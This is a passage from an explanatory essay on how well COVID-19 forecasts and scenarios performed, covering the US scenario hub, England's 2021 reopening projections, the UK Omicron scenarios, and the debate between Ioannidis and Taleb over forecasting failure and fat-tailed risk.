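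Shared assumptions can still be wrong. In spring 2021 the hub projected that US hospitalisations and deaths would fall sharply by July, but the Delta variant caused a large new wave. Emily Howerton and other members of the hub reported in 2023 that its scenarios lasted an average of 22 weeks before a new variant or another change made them obsolete. When the assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes.

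England's plan for leaving lockdown in 2021 was a good test of longer projections, because the government published the steps in advance and largely followed them, although it delayed the last one by four weeks. Matt Keeling and colleagues at the University of Warwick produced six sets of projections during the year, using a deterministic compartmental model with age groups. They later found that hospital admissions up to September 2021 had mostly stayed within their 95% intervals. The biggest uncertainties were how well vaccines would work against new variants and how quickly people would return to normal life. The team was assessing its own work, and outcomes fall within wide intervals more easily, but the deterministic model did give ministers a usable range several months ahead.

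The British Omicron scenarios of December 2021 did much worse. The government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, published scenarios in which deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day without restrictions beyond "Plan B", which included masks, working from home and vaccine passes. England added no further restrictions, as the scenarios had assumed. Average daily deaths in the whole United Kingdom peaked at fewer than 300, less than half the lowest figure in that range.

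The main problem was that the scenarios did not allow for Omicron being much milder than Delta. Critics pointed this out, and early reports from South Africa had suggested that it might be. By the end of December, the UK Health Security Agency put the risk of hospital admission with Omicron at about a third of the risk with Delta. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the range would become 200 to 2,000 a day, which includes the actual peak. Many people had also reduced their contacts before Christmas.

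Graham Medley, who chaired the committee, defended its choice of scenarios on Twitter. He argued that ministers needed to know about situations that would require a decision, and that a mild wave would not require one. That is a sensible way to plan for emergencies, but it makes the published range unsuitable as a forecast. Readers who saw 600 to 6,000 naturally assumed that the actual figure would fall within that range.

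### Whether forecasting failed

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, and the statisticians Cripps and Tanner had already declared in June 2020 that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. They collected examples of failed predictions and argued that exaggerated forecasts had led governments to prolong lockdowns and hospitals to turn away other patients.

Some of these projections are hard to defend because the forecasters knew about the reopening and still overestimated its effect many times over. A simulator from Massachusetts General Hospital projected more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month, even if the state lifted restrictions gradually. Georgia reopened and had 896 deaths. An internal US government projection from early May put deaths at about 3,000 a day nationally by 1 June, when the actual number was 731.

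Other examples are weaker. In June 2020 Ashish Jha, director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Ioannidis and colleagues listed this among the failures because daily deaths dropped soon afterwards. They kept it in their August version, with a note that deaths had since risen again. The country passed 200,000 deaths on 22 September, as Jha had predicted.

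Their test of next-day forecasts was also harsher than it sounds. In most states, each of the four models came within 10% of the actual number of deaths less than 20% of the time. But if a state expects ten deaths a day and deaths occur independently, even a forecaster who knows the true average will come that close only about 24% of the time. With 100 expected deaths, this rises to about 70%. Irregular weekend reporting makes accurate forecasts even harder. The models' poor interval coverage is better evidence that they failed, because good prediction intervals allow for this variation.

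Ioannidis acknowledges in the paper that he had made a bad forecast of his own. In April 2020 he estimated that there would be fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, but by late June there had been about 116,000, about three times as many. His estimate was an informal judgement, not the output of a compartmental model. He attributed the error to, among other things, his own willingness to behave "like an expert (i.e. a fool)" and missing data on nursing homes.

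The list of causes given by Ioannidis and colleagues only partly supports the call for more complex models. It includes the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, but also "lack of determinacy", by which they meant that stochastic models can give unstable answers if modellers run them too few times. Most of the other causes, such as poor data, secrecy and groupthink, can affect any kind of model.

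Modellers replied that critics had confused warnings with forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that the largest death totals were worst cases without any intervention, and that a frightening prediction can change behaviour enough that it does not come true. This answers complaints about the no-action figure of 510,000 British deaths, but not about the Georgia forecast, which was for a policy the state actually followed.

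Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, and his colleagues Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that forecasters were wrong to publish single numbers and that critics were wrong to judge them by those numbers. Pandemic deaths, they say, have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events dominate the total. The chance of more than x deaths falls roughly as x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent (unrelated to the α in the interval score). If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so no amount of past data will give a reliable average. Cirillo and Taleb had estimated α at below 1 from 72 historical epidemics.

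Exponential growth can produce such a distribution from quite ordinary uncertainty. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor X = e^r, and that r, the growth rate added up over the whole period, follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ. Then

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = x^(−λ).

With λ = ½, the value Taleb and colleagues use, half of outbreaks grow less than fourfold, but one in ten grows more than a hundredfold and one in a hundred more than ten-thousandfold. The average is infinite, even though r itself does not look extreme. A single forecast of X would therefore be nearly meaningless. Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for the extremes and act early.

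Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics were a biased sample, because historians record disasters and forget small outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues answered that they were studying only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 gave similar exponents. The subsets show that the result doesn't depend on a few events, but they cannot correct for epidemics missing from the list. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll is finite, though it may be too unstable to estimate.

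The fat-tail argument is strongest at the start of a pandemic, when nobody knows the growth rate or how long growth will last. It is much weaker against a forecast of deaths two weeks ahead, when most of those who will die have already caught the virus. It also applies mainly to single-number forecasts, and Ioannidis and colleagues agreed that forecasters should give a whole distribution. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded, as quoted by Taleb and colleagues, that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

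Taleb and colleagues also argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have reacted to it. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that unpredictable policy has a similar effect. But taken too far, the argument would excuse every forecast that turned out too high. A modeller who uses it should have evidence that people changed their behaviour, and should have said beforehand what the forecast assumed.

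In *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the International Institute of Forecasters wrote that Ioannidis regarded forecasts as necessary but unreliable, while Taleb thought it a mistake to base decisions on single-valued forecasts at all. Both wrote before most of the systematic evaluations, which show that forecasts of deaths were useful up to about four weeks ahead, especially when many models were combined. It is too strong to say that those forecasts failed, but fair to say it of many case forecasts during surges, when even the 95% intervals missed more than half of the outcomes.
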